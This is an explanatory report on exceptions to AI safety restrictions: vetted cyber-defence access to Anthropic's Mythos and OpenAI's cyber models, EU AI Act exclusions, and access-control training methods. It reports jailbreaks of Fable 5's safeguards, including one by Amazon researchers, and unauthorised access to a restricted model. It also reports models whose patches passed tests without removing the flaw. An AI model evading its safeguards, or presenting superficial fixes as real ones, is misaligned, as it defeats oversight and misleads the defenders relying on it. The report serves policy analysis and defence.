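# When AI Safety Rules Should Make Exceptions for Cyber Defence, Medical Research and Other Fields

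## What a domain exception is and what it must achieve

A domain exception, or carve-out, exempts a named field, purpose or group of users from a rule that keeps an AI capability from everyone else. For example, the AI company Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is on general sale and has safeguards, meaning filters and trained refusals that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations in cyber defence or the life sciences that pass Anthropic's vetting can use it. Two customers who ask the same question about a software flaw may therefore get different answers from the same underlying model, because Anthropic has vetted only one of them.

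The general rule here is the restriction, which may withhold a model, filter what it will do or forbid anyone to train it. A legislature may set the restriction or, as here, the company that built the model. Restrictions hurt legitimate users because much of what they cover is dual-use, meaning useful for both protective or peaceful work and harmful work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. Both can ask in the same words, so a filter based only on wording will turn away some vaccine researchers and help some attackers, wherever its designers set the threshold. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking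 ones, or claim in the chat to work on vaccines.

Wybitul proposes checking something harder to invent: an identity document, an employer or a government biosafety certificate. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and tell the user which credential gives access to that category of knowledge. The basic reason for having exceptions is that they bring in facts about the person that no filter can find in the text. They also create new ways to fail. The people who do the vetting may approve an applicant who will misuse the capability (false admission). An honest user's access may pass to others through theft, sharing or resale (diversion). Over the years, an exception may also expand beyond the users or purposes that justified it (scope widening).

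### Kinds of exception

An exception by user covers named people or organisations, as in the Mythos programme. An exception by purpose is limited to a particular kind of work. The life sciences programme in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, an announcement of September 2026, adds such a limit by relaxing the biology filters for professional research. It leaves every other safeguard on, so a biologist gets no extra help with hacking. An exception by model exempts a type of system, whoever runs it. For instance, a law that limits general-purpose models could exempt narrow models built for a single kind of task, such as designing proteins. Exceptions can also depend on place. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, while Anthropic worked with the US government on wider access.

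Most real exceptions mix these criteria, some of which are much easier to check than others. A company can verify a passport or an address before it grants an exception, but it can judge a user's purpose only afterwards, from what the user does, and that purpose can change at any time. Exceptions based on purpose therefore depend on monitoring. Anthropic, for example, keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse.

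Loosening a rule for everyone is different from making an exception to it. For example, Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, which it did not allow with Fable 5, but not to write code that exploits them. It expected this change and other refinements to make its cyber filters intervene about 60% less often per session for programmers. Because the change applied to everyone, Anthropic did not need to vet users. Where a restriction can be narrowed this way, doing so is usually simpler than making an exception.

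Exceptions for using a model also need to be distinguished from exceptions for training one. When a vetted laboratory sends queries to Mythos, the trained network stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so the company can monitor the queries and close the account at any time. Some proposals to halt frontier AI would instead allow training for medicine or safety research. Whoever trains a model under such an exception has their own copy, and revoking it would require recovering every copy of the file. Regulators can cap the computation used in a training run, usually counted in FLOP (single floating-point calculations), but it is harder for them to restrict the resulting model to its declared purpose. In Anthropic's tests, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell,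 although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task.

### Exclusion without a licence: the EU AI Act

The broadest sort of exception imposes no requirements on those who rely on it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024 and contains two. *Article 2* excludes any system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the operator is a ministry or a private contractor. It also excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. Developers who believe they qualify for either exclusion can proceed without applying or getting a licence. The European Commission lists a further exemption for research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market.

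Neither of the two main exclusions, for military systems and for research, rests on a finding that the excluded systems are less dangerous. Recital 24, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, bases the military exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy under international law. The preamble bases the research exclusion on freedom of science and the legislators' wish not to undermine research and development. These may be good arguments about who has the power to regulate and about a liberty worth protecting, but they do not bear on how much harm an excluded system could do.

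Because nobody checks in advance who qualifies for an exception, much depends on the words "exclusively" and "sole". A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice, and expects legal uncertainty as a result. A counter-terrorism unit inside a police force, for example, could plausibly claim to do either.

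Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers whether the research exclusion covers companies that use their best models in-house before release, or instead of it. OpenAI, for example, ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. If a company uses such a model to design its successor, it is unclear whether that counts as scientific research. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, reads the law as covering internal models unless their developer built and deployed them specifically and solely for scientific research, but treats the question as open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so a generous reading of the exclusion would exempt one of the uses that the code's drafters singled out.

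The same body of law now contains a much narrower exception, for work that helps to enforce the rule it is exempt from. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Its preamble leaves room for authorities who need such material to investigate crime, and for testers who check whether a system complies with the ban.

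### Three ways to build one

A company can give some users more access by making changes at several levels of the system. The simplest method is to switch off filters for approved accounts without changing the model. Fable 5, the June 2026 version, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests in sensitive fields such as cyber security and biology. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model answered instead. Anthropic removed the cyber classifiers for the first users of Mythos 5. A company can switch filters off for one field at a time and restore them later. However, the public model still has the dangerous capability, and a successful jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, would make it available to anyone. Testers in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute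 made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Removing a model's outer filters does not remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained further on security tasks and trained to refuse less. On an internal set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing authentication, Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

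OpenAI designed that test to measure refusals of the riskiest requests, so it is a poor guide to code review or incident response, for which the company recommends Blue. The permissive model beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits but did worse on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to the model sometimes producing shorter reports. On this evidence, the fine-tuning reduced refusals more than it improved skill. It also left the company with a second model that will do most things in its field for anyone who has the login. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which announced the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber, accepted that such models need more restrictive deployment and warned that customers who want no record kept of their use might face limits.

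The most thorough method keeps the knowledge out of the public model from the start. For example, developers remove virology papers from the public model's training data but include them when training a version that only vetted users can reach. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this division, and adds that a developer could train the missing material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it quite expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separately trained models a gold standard, because it is harder to extract knowledge from a model that was never trained on it. This method is expensive because each combination of permissions needs its own training run.

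They instead trained one network with a small removable module for each of four fields, which were virology, cyber security, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Text from a field always updated that field's module, but only sometimes updated the main layers that all fields share. A provider can then turn the virology module off for the public and on for vetted biologists. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the results came close to those of training separate models on filtered data, and supporting five sets of permissions took a fifth as much training.

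Roland and colleagues measured removal by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same proficiency. With only half the training data labelled, their network performed on the switched-off fields as well as the ordinary model had after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for models trained on filtered data. The network therefore still had considerable ability in those fields. The researchers suspect that, in small models, most of what remains is general command of language, and the gap did widen as the models grew. But they tested resistance only against light retraining, on about half a million tokens (fragments of text), and do not know how the modules would fare in the later training that turns a raw network into an assistant. Some fields may also be too entangled to separate cleanly, since vaccine makers and weapons makers need much of the same knowledge.

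### Differential access

The exception described so far relieves people whom a restriction catches by accident. In cyber security, a bolder argument called differential access holds that developers should shape access with the aim of giving defenders an advantage over attackers. Attackers can get around a restriction by using open models a little behind the frontier, stealing a better one or, if they are a state, building their own. A restriction that denies everyone therefore most affects those who obey it, and it risks an "offensive overhang", a period in which organisations face attackers whose tools their own staff have never been able to use.

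How tightly developers should restrict access to a model depends on what it can do. For lower-risk capabilities, the advice is to promote access through open release, early trials and money for firms that build defensive products. In the middle range, developers should manage access by verifying customers, sorting them into tiers and monitoring them. A major maker of operating systems might get a model with minimal safeguards, while a small security vendor might get help with a proof-of-concept exploit but not with planning an attack on a particular target. Everybody else would use the model with its ordinary safeguards. The last approach, deny by default, is for models that would give a criminal gang the powers of a state, or find flaws faster than anyone could disclose and patch them. Even then, a handful of defenders should benefit, perhaps by using the model on secured terminals or by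 having the operator run simulated attacks for them without handing over the model.

Proponents admit that strict access tiers favour well-resourced organisations. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are among the easiest targets and the least able to pass vetting or to use what they would get. The usual answer is to choose defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. But those firms are also the most valuable targets, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts gets the excepted model as well. A larger uncertainty is whether attackers already have a comparable capability or soon will. If so, the overhang is real and delay is harmful. If they have no other way to get the capability, the exception may give it to them. The argument is also about software, where whoever finds a flaw first can often fix it, so extending it to other fields requires new evidence.

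### A test

A rough sum makes these considerations comparable. Suppose that A people or organisations apply, and that a share m of them are malicious. The vetting admits a share t of the legitimate applicants and a share f of the malicious ones. Each legitimate user who gets in produces a benefit b, and each malicious one does extra harm h. L is the loss to expect from diversion, and C the cost of running the scheme. The exception pays if

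A[(1 − m)tb − mfh] > L + C

The harm h counts only harm beyond what freely available models already allow. Anthropic uses "uplift" similarly, to mean help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. The benefit b is likewise measured against what the user would get without the exception. A Fable user who trips a filter still gets an answer from a weaker model, so b is only the added benefit of the answer Mythos would give. As free models catch up, h and b both shrink, until neither the restriction nor the exception has much effect.

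The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units, and only illustrate how the sum behaves. In the base case, there are 1,000 applicants, 1% of whom are malicious. The vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. The other values are b = 1, h = 500, L = 300 and C = 100.

| Invented case | Benefit | Harm from false admissions | L + C | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 891 | 250 | 400 | +241 |
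| h rises to 5,000 | 891 | 2,500 | 400 | −2,009 |
| Stricter vetting (t = 60%, f = 1%), h = 500 | 594 | 50 | 400 | +144 |
| Stricter vetting, h = 5,000 | 594 | 500 | 400 | −306 |
| b, h and L all ten times the base | 8,910 | 2,500 | 3,100 | +3,310 |
| b three times the base, h and L ten times | 2,673 | 2,500 | 3,100 | −2,927 |

In the base case, the scheme breaks even when vetting lets through 9.8% of malicious applicants. When h is 5,000, the break-even rate falls to just under 1%, assuming vetting still admits nine in ten honest applicants. Tighter checks that also turn away honest users make the outcome worse when h is low, but when h is high they prevent most of the loss, though not all of it here.

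Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement if providers ask for it only where they would otherwise refuse, because the honest user gains an option and loses nothing. This is true for the user, but verification is an improvement for everyone else only if f is low enough given h. Wybitul accepts this condition by requiring checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. An exclusion with no licence has no checks, so t and f are both 100% and C is close to zero. On the base figures, it would lose 4,310. Such an exclusion is justified only if there are very few malicious users, if each does very little extra harm, or if there is a reason outside this calculation, such as the division of powers in the EU treaties.

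The sum is limited because nobody knows m with any confidence, and an average does not distinguish many small frauds from one catastrophe. L also depends on how the developer builds the exception, since a stolen login is more useful to an attacker if the model is permissive than if it still refuses the worst requests.

Greater capability can make an exception more or less worthwhile, because it raises b, h and L together. A model that finds more flaws for a hospital's security team also finds more for attackers, and is more worth stealing. Wybitul argues that this joint rise in value and danger strengthens the business case for access controls. It does strengthen the case for vetting people rather than guessing their intentions from their words, but it leaves open whether to admit them. If all three quantities grow tenfold, the base case improves from +241 to +3,310. If the benefit only triples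 while the other two grow tenfold, the same scheme loses 2,927. The share of malicious applicants may also rise, since a more useful model gives attackers more reason to apply.

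## Cyber defence: vetted access to the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI both withhold their most capable hacking models from the public and give them to vetted defenders, because knowledge of a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. For example, Anthropic's public list of flaws (2026) includes one in smart-card software that copied text of any length into a 32-byte space, so longer text spilled into neighbouring memory. A defender who notices the missing length check can add one, while an attacker can look for text that spills over in a way that changes what the program does. Security researchers call such an input, or the code that produces it, an exploit. Defenders write exploits too, since a working demonstration is the best evidence that a suspected flaw is real. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example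 of a request that could come from either side.

After a flaw is found, an attacker has less left to do than a defender. The defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, release it and wait for users to install it. The release also shows attackers where the flaw was. A head start for defenders therefore helps only if they fix flaws, and users install the fixes, before attackers get comparable tools. A list of unfixed flaws would also help any attacker who stole it.

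### Anthropic's chosen partners

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, mostly without human steering. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and feared that some would take less care, so it set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use the model first. Willison (2026), an independent developer, backed the decision on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting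 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

The eleven launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In return, partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned as far as they could.

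The criterion became more explicit when the company admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The new group covered power, water, healthcare and communications in more than 15 countries. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

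In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it lacked safeguards good enough to release such a model generally, and that to its knowledge every other developer did too. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it now considered robust enough. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, the version without the cyber filters, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A US export order soon temporarily suspended both models.

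Anthropic offers a separate route through Claude Security, its product that scans a company's code and suggests patches. Since 21 August, those scans have been able to run on Mythos 5. The customer gets a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a proposed fix, but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model towards harm.

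This reduces but does not eliminate the need to judge a customer's purpose. The customer cannot ask for an exploit, but a list of unpatched flaws also helps attackers. Most commercial software contains open-source components that many other firms also run, so scanning one firm's code can expose flaws in theirs. Anthropic intends the scans for code the customer owns and sells them only to companies on its Enterprise plans.

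### From a list to an application form

On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously relaxed safeguards on weaker models for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all with access to Mythos, and Glasswing members moved to the highest. When Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, new users could apply for it through this programme or its life sciences counterpart.

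| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits | Organisations whose testing teams do mainly offensive work | 75 | Two weeks |
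| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

The checks are stricter for more dangerous work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires individuals applying for Defense Access to show a passport or similar document, and they may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registered name and number and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a client reference or a redacted report. Companies that test their own systems must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves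 each test in advance.

These requirements differ in how much they establish. An identity document shows who is applying, while a record of past client work is some evidence of what the applicant will do. A credit for reporting a flaw is becoming weaker evidence, since anyone can now use public models to find many flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The credit still shows that the firm has at least once reported a flaw instead of using or selling it.

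Other conditions aim to prevent diversion. Members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, even members in the lowest tier must use phishing-resistant login methods and stop using long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. An organisation that exceeds its maximum number of users loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

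No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage or interference with elections. Members may work only on their own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. At first, Anthropic considered only services in which the member's staff ran the model and delivered finished work. It has since begun to accept defensive products that customers operate themselves, provided the customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic has widened the scope, but in steps and with a new approval for each product.

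Organisations that already had an exemption from Anthropic's data retention can keep it for internal work. Anthropic therefore has less data to examine if it later suspects that someone has abused the access.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from October, also listed reasons for turning applicants away. These included the risk that a government could compel a member to hand over its access, and the risk that a firm mainly serving military, intelligence or police customers could pass capabilities on. Anthropic said it was more cautious in such cases. The EU AI Act, by contrast, does not cover military and national security systems at all. The difference makes sense if a restriction is meant to prevent harm, since a military customer may have lawful reasons for wanting the most dangerous uses. Anthropic has since removed the list, so unsuccessful applicants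 now have less information about why they might have been rejected.

### OpenAI's open application

In February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme had a different emphasis from Glasswing, and OpenAI described it as based on identity and trust. The model was already available, but its filters could interrupt legitimate security work. Developers who needed it for riskier tasks could seek trusted access, while researchers and teams who needed something more permissive could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Even approved users could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems destructively or without authorisation.

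OpenAI then introduced more permissive models. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April and gave it to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain to examine its abilities and safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed as a preview, which OpenAI will retire in February 2027. In August the company sorted its users into the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers and reserved GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red.

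On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group within the Daybreak Red tier, with the rest of the tier to follow. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) says users must belong to Daybreak Red, get a further approval for this model, and use single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes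 soon after getting the reports. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities Critical, the top level of its own risk scale.

### Found, reported, fixed

For software that companies maintain themselves, the early results were good. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. Some of that increase may come from practice, but this is one of the few direct comparisons between the restricted model and a public one.

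Work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has gone much more slowly. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself and publishes its progress. Openwall (2026) archives the figures for May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for September.

| Anthropic's open-source findings in 2026 | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
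|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in its public ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

The two bottom rows have caused an argument. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, and has followed the project since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he used the ledger, a register of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the ledger's 7,349 entries in November into 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

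KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published on a German site, checked these numbers and found them correct but incomplete. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The choice of figure matters most for the trend. Garrity counted only 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's total rose by 208. He had noticed the gap between the two counts in September and suspected poor record-keeping. He may be right, but records that lag behind the fixes are a poor measure of how fast maintainers are working.

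Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidate findings, which makes the result look worse than it is. Anthropic or its contractors had not yet reported 32,879 of those candidates, about 87%, to maintainers. There was also a delay after reporting, as maintainers had not patched about 88% of the candidates they received, down from 94% in May.

Even by the higher count, most reported flaws remain open, partly because of the quality of the reports. The external security firms that check findings for Anthropic had reviewed only 6,376, of which they confirmed 94.2%. Of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, 3,225 were sent without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for all findings. Claude also gave higher severity ratings than maintainers did. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's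 count in September.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a small project that produces a widely used program for transferring data. He received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in Garrity's count, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but low in severity, and nine still awaited a verdict. Someone has to read every report to find this out. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly, because it was receiving too many from all sources to handle privately. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

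*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports a test at the software company 1Password of whether models can write the patches too. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the relaxed safeguards of the two access programmes, to fix six serious and complicated flaws. They varied the instructions and the amount of feedback, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else by mistake. Few patches succeeded, and many fixed only some of the vulnerable code or passed the tests without removing the cause.

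The six flaws were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests that a defender needs both access to a model and a skilled engineer who knows the code. Large firms have such engineers. In May, Anthropic's corporate customers used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November, though the two sets of flaws probably differed in difficulty.

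It is harder to establish whether the programmes have prevented attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November, and found that attackers had exploited two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if the scheme were working, because its purpose is to have flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. The count also omits any flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products without publishing them.

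### Unauthorised access

An unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch, according to a headline from VKTR, a technology news site. If the report is accurate, careful selection of partners was not enough to prevent misuse of access, even with only about 50 partners. Each partner has employees and contractors, and the model is only as secure as the weakest account among them. The later rules on expiring keys, managed devices and user limits are aimed at this problem more than at dishonest applicants.

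False claims of defensive purpose are harder for outsiders to detect. A penetration tester may run the same commands as an attacker, but with the permission of the system's owner. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that they have permission for each test, but it would have to contact the owners to verify this. The company can look for suspicious patterns in a member's traffic and withdraw access if it finds them, but by then the member may already have an exploit that works without the model.

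### A chosen list or open criteria

Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic selected, while OpenAI emphasised breadth. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that strong tools should reach defenders widely, including non-profits and small teams, with more access for those who can show more reason for trust. This favours objective criteria, because a company that picks its partners will mostly pick organisations it already knows, and it cannot know every team that looks after an important piece of software. Published criteria let such teams come forward, let rejected applicants see what was missing, and leave less room for lobbying. By June, organisations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

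One argument for limiting access to a short list of organisations is that a few large software suppliers protect far more people than the same number of ordinary firms, and an AI company can examine 50 organisations much more closely than 5,000. Attackers can also prepare to meet published criteria. A hostile government could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. Some of the checks that would stop it, such as assessing whether a state could compel the company to share its access, require judgement and are hard to reduce to a checklist.

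The two programmes have differed less in practice than in principle. Of the 17 companies OpenAI named as early participants in April, eight were large banks or investment firms, and five had also been launch partners in Glasswing. By October Anthropic had opened applications to individuals, and in November OpenAI restricted its newest model to a select group. Both companies seem to limit a new capability to a short list of users at first, then accept applications once they know more about it.

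That order makes sense because turning away honest defenders is justified only while admitting an attacker by mistake would add a lot to what attackers can already do. Anthropic took six months to move from one approach to the other, but neither company has published a rule for when to make the change.

### Who is left out

O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that vetting protects companies that can afford the necessary contracts, but not the open-source projects they depend on, which can't. When similar tools reach attackers, the consequences will fall on the maintainers of these projects.

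Both companies have tried to address this with credits and free services. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source security in August, and in October it launched OSS Scanner, which checks projects for free at their maintainers' request. Individual maintainers can also apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. The formal exclusion is therefore much weaker than it was in April. But maintainers still lack time, and credits and scans don't solve that because they produce more findings for the same people to read. A grant that pays an engineer to fix flaws would address the shortage directly. Part of Anthropic's new fund comes closer to this because it is for organisations that patch widely used projects, but it is also in credits.

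The advantage to large firms is partly intended, since fixing Windows or Linux helps everyone who runs them. It is harder to defend when the chosen firms sell security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were both in the first group, so smaller competitors without access faced rivals with a better tool. The October tiers reduce this advantage by giving small testing firms their own way to qualify, though those without a known credential must be at least a year old and provide more documents. Independent researchers still cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record.

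Both companies also write their own rules. OpenAI designed the scale on which it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and then decided who could have the model. Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough for a public release, and may withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Anthropic can reply that somebody had to choose quickly in April and that no public body was ready. That defence was reasonable for an emergency measure but is weaker for a permanent programme. At the launch, the company suggested that an independent body, with members from industry and government, might eventually take over such projects. For now, the US government helps to review applications for the highest tier, which provides an outside check but also gives one country influence over who may test power grids and banks elsewhere.

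### How long the head start lasts

Rival models limit what any of these arrangements can achieve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that some could release them without safeguards. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Cyber suggest that the forecast was realistic. A joint report by three security organisations, described by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers using AI will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

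Open-source maintainers patched 208 of the reported flaws in the eight weeks to 2 November, or about 26 a week. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take more than three years. Even if half of those reports turned out to be mistaken or not worth fixing, and Anthropic reported nothing new, the rest would take over a year and a half. Some of these flaws will be trivial, and a few of the fixes will matter much more than the rest, but the backlog will far outlast the head start unless maintainers become much faster.

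Other people are already finding some of the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it, and the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Some of these duplicates may be repeats of Anthropic's own findings. The rest suggest that keeping a flaw private protects software for less time than it used to, because an attacker with a comparable model could find the same flaw independently.

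For software whose owners can patch it promptly, there is still a good case that vetted access is better than withholding a model entirely or releasing it to everyone. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to nobody, Mozilla and the other partners would have gone into 2027 with more flaws in their products. A general release in April would have given attackers the same tool before any of the fixes existed. The case is weaker for volunteer projects, where a vetted user can find a flaw in minutes and then wait months for someone to fix it. Admitting more users to the programme will do little for those projects without more people to check reports and write patches.

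## The June 2026 US export order and its exemption for trusted partners

Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos until June 2026, when the US government took over part of that choice. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals everywhere from using either model unless Anthropic first got a licence. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The letter announcing the ban arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

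On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 (filtered) | Who could use Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) |
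|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### How dangerous was it?

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In writing, Lutnick's stated concern was that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern and deployed there, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

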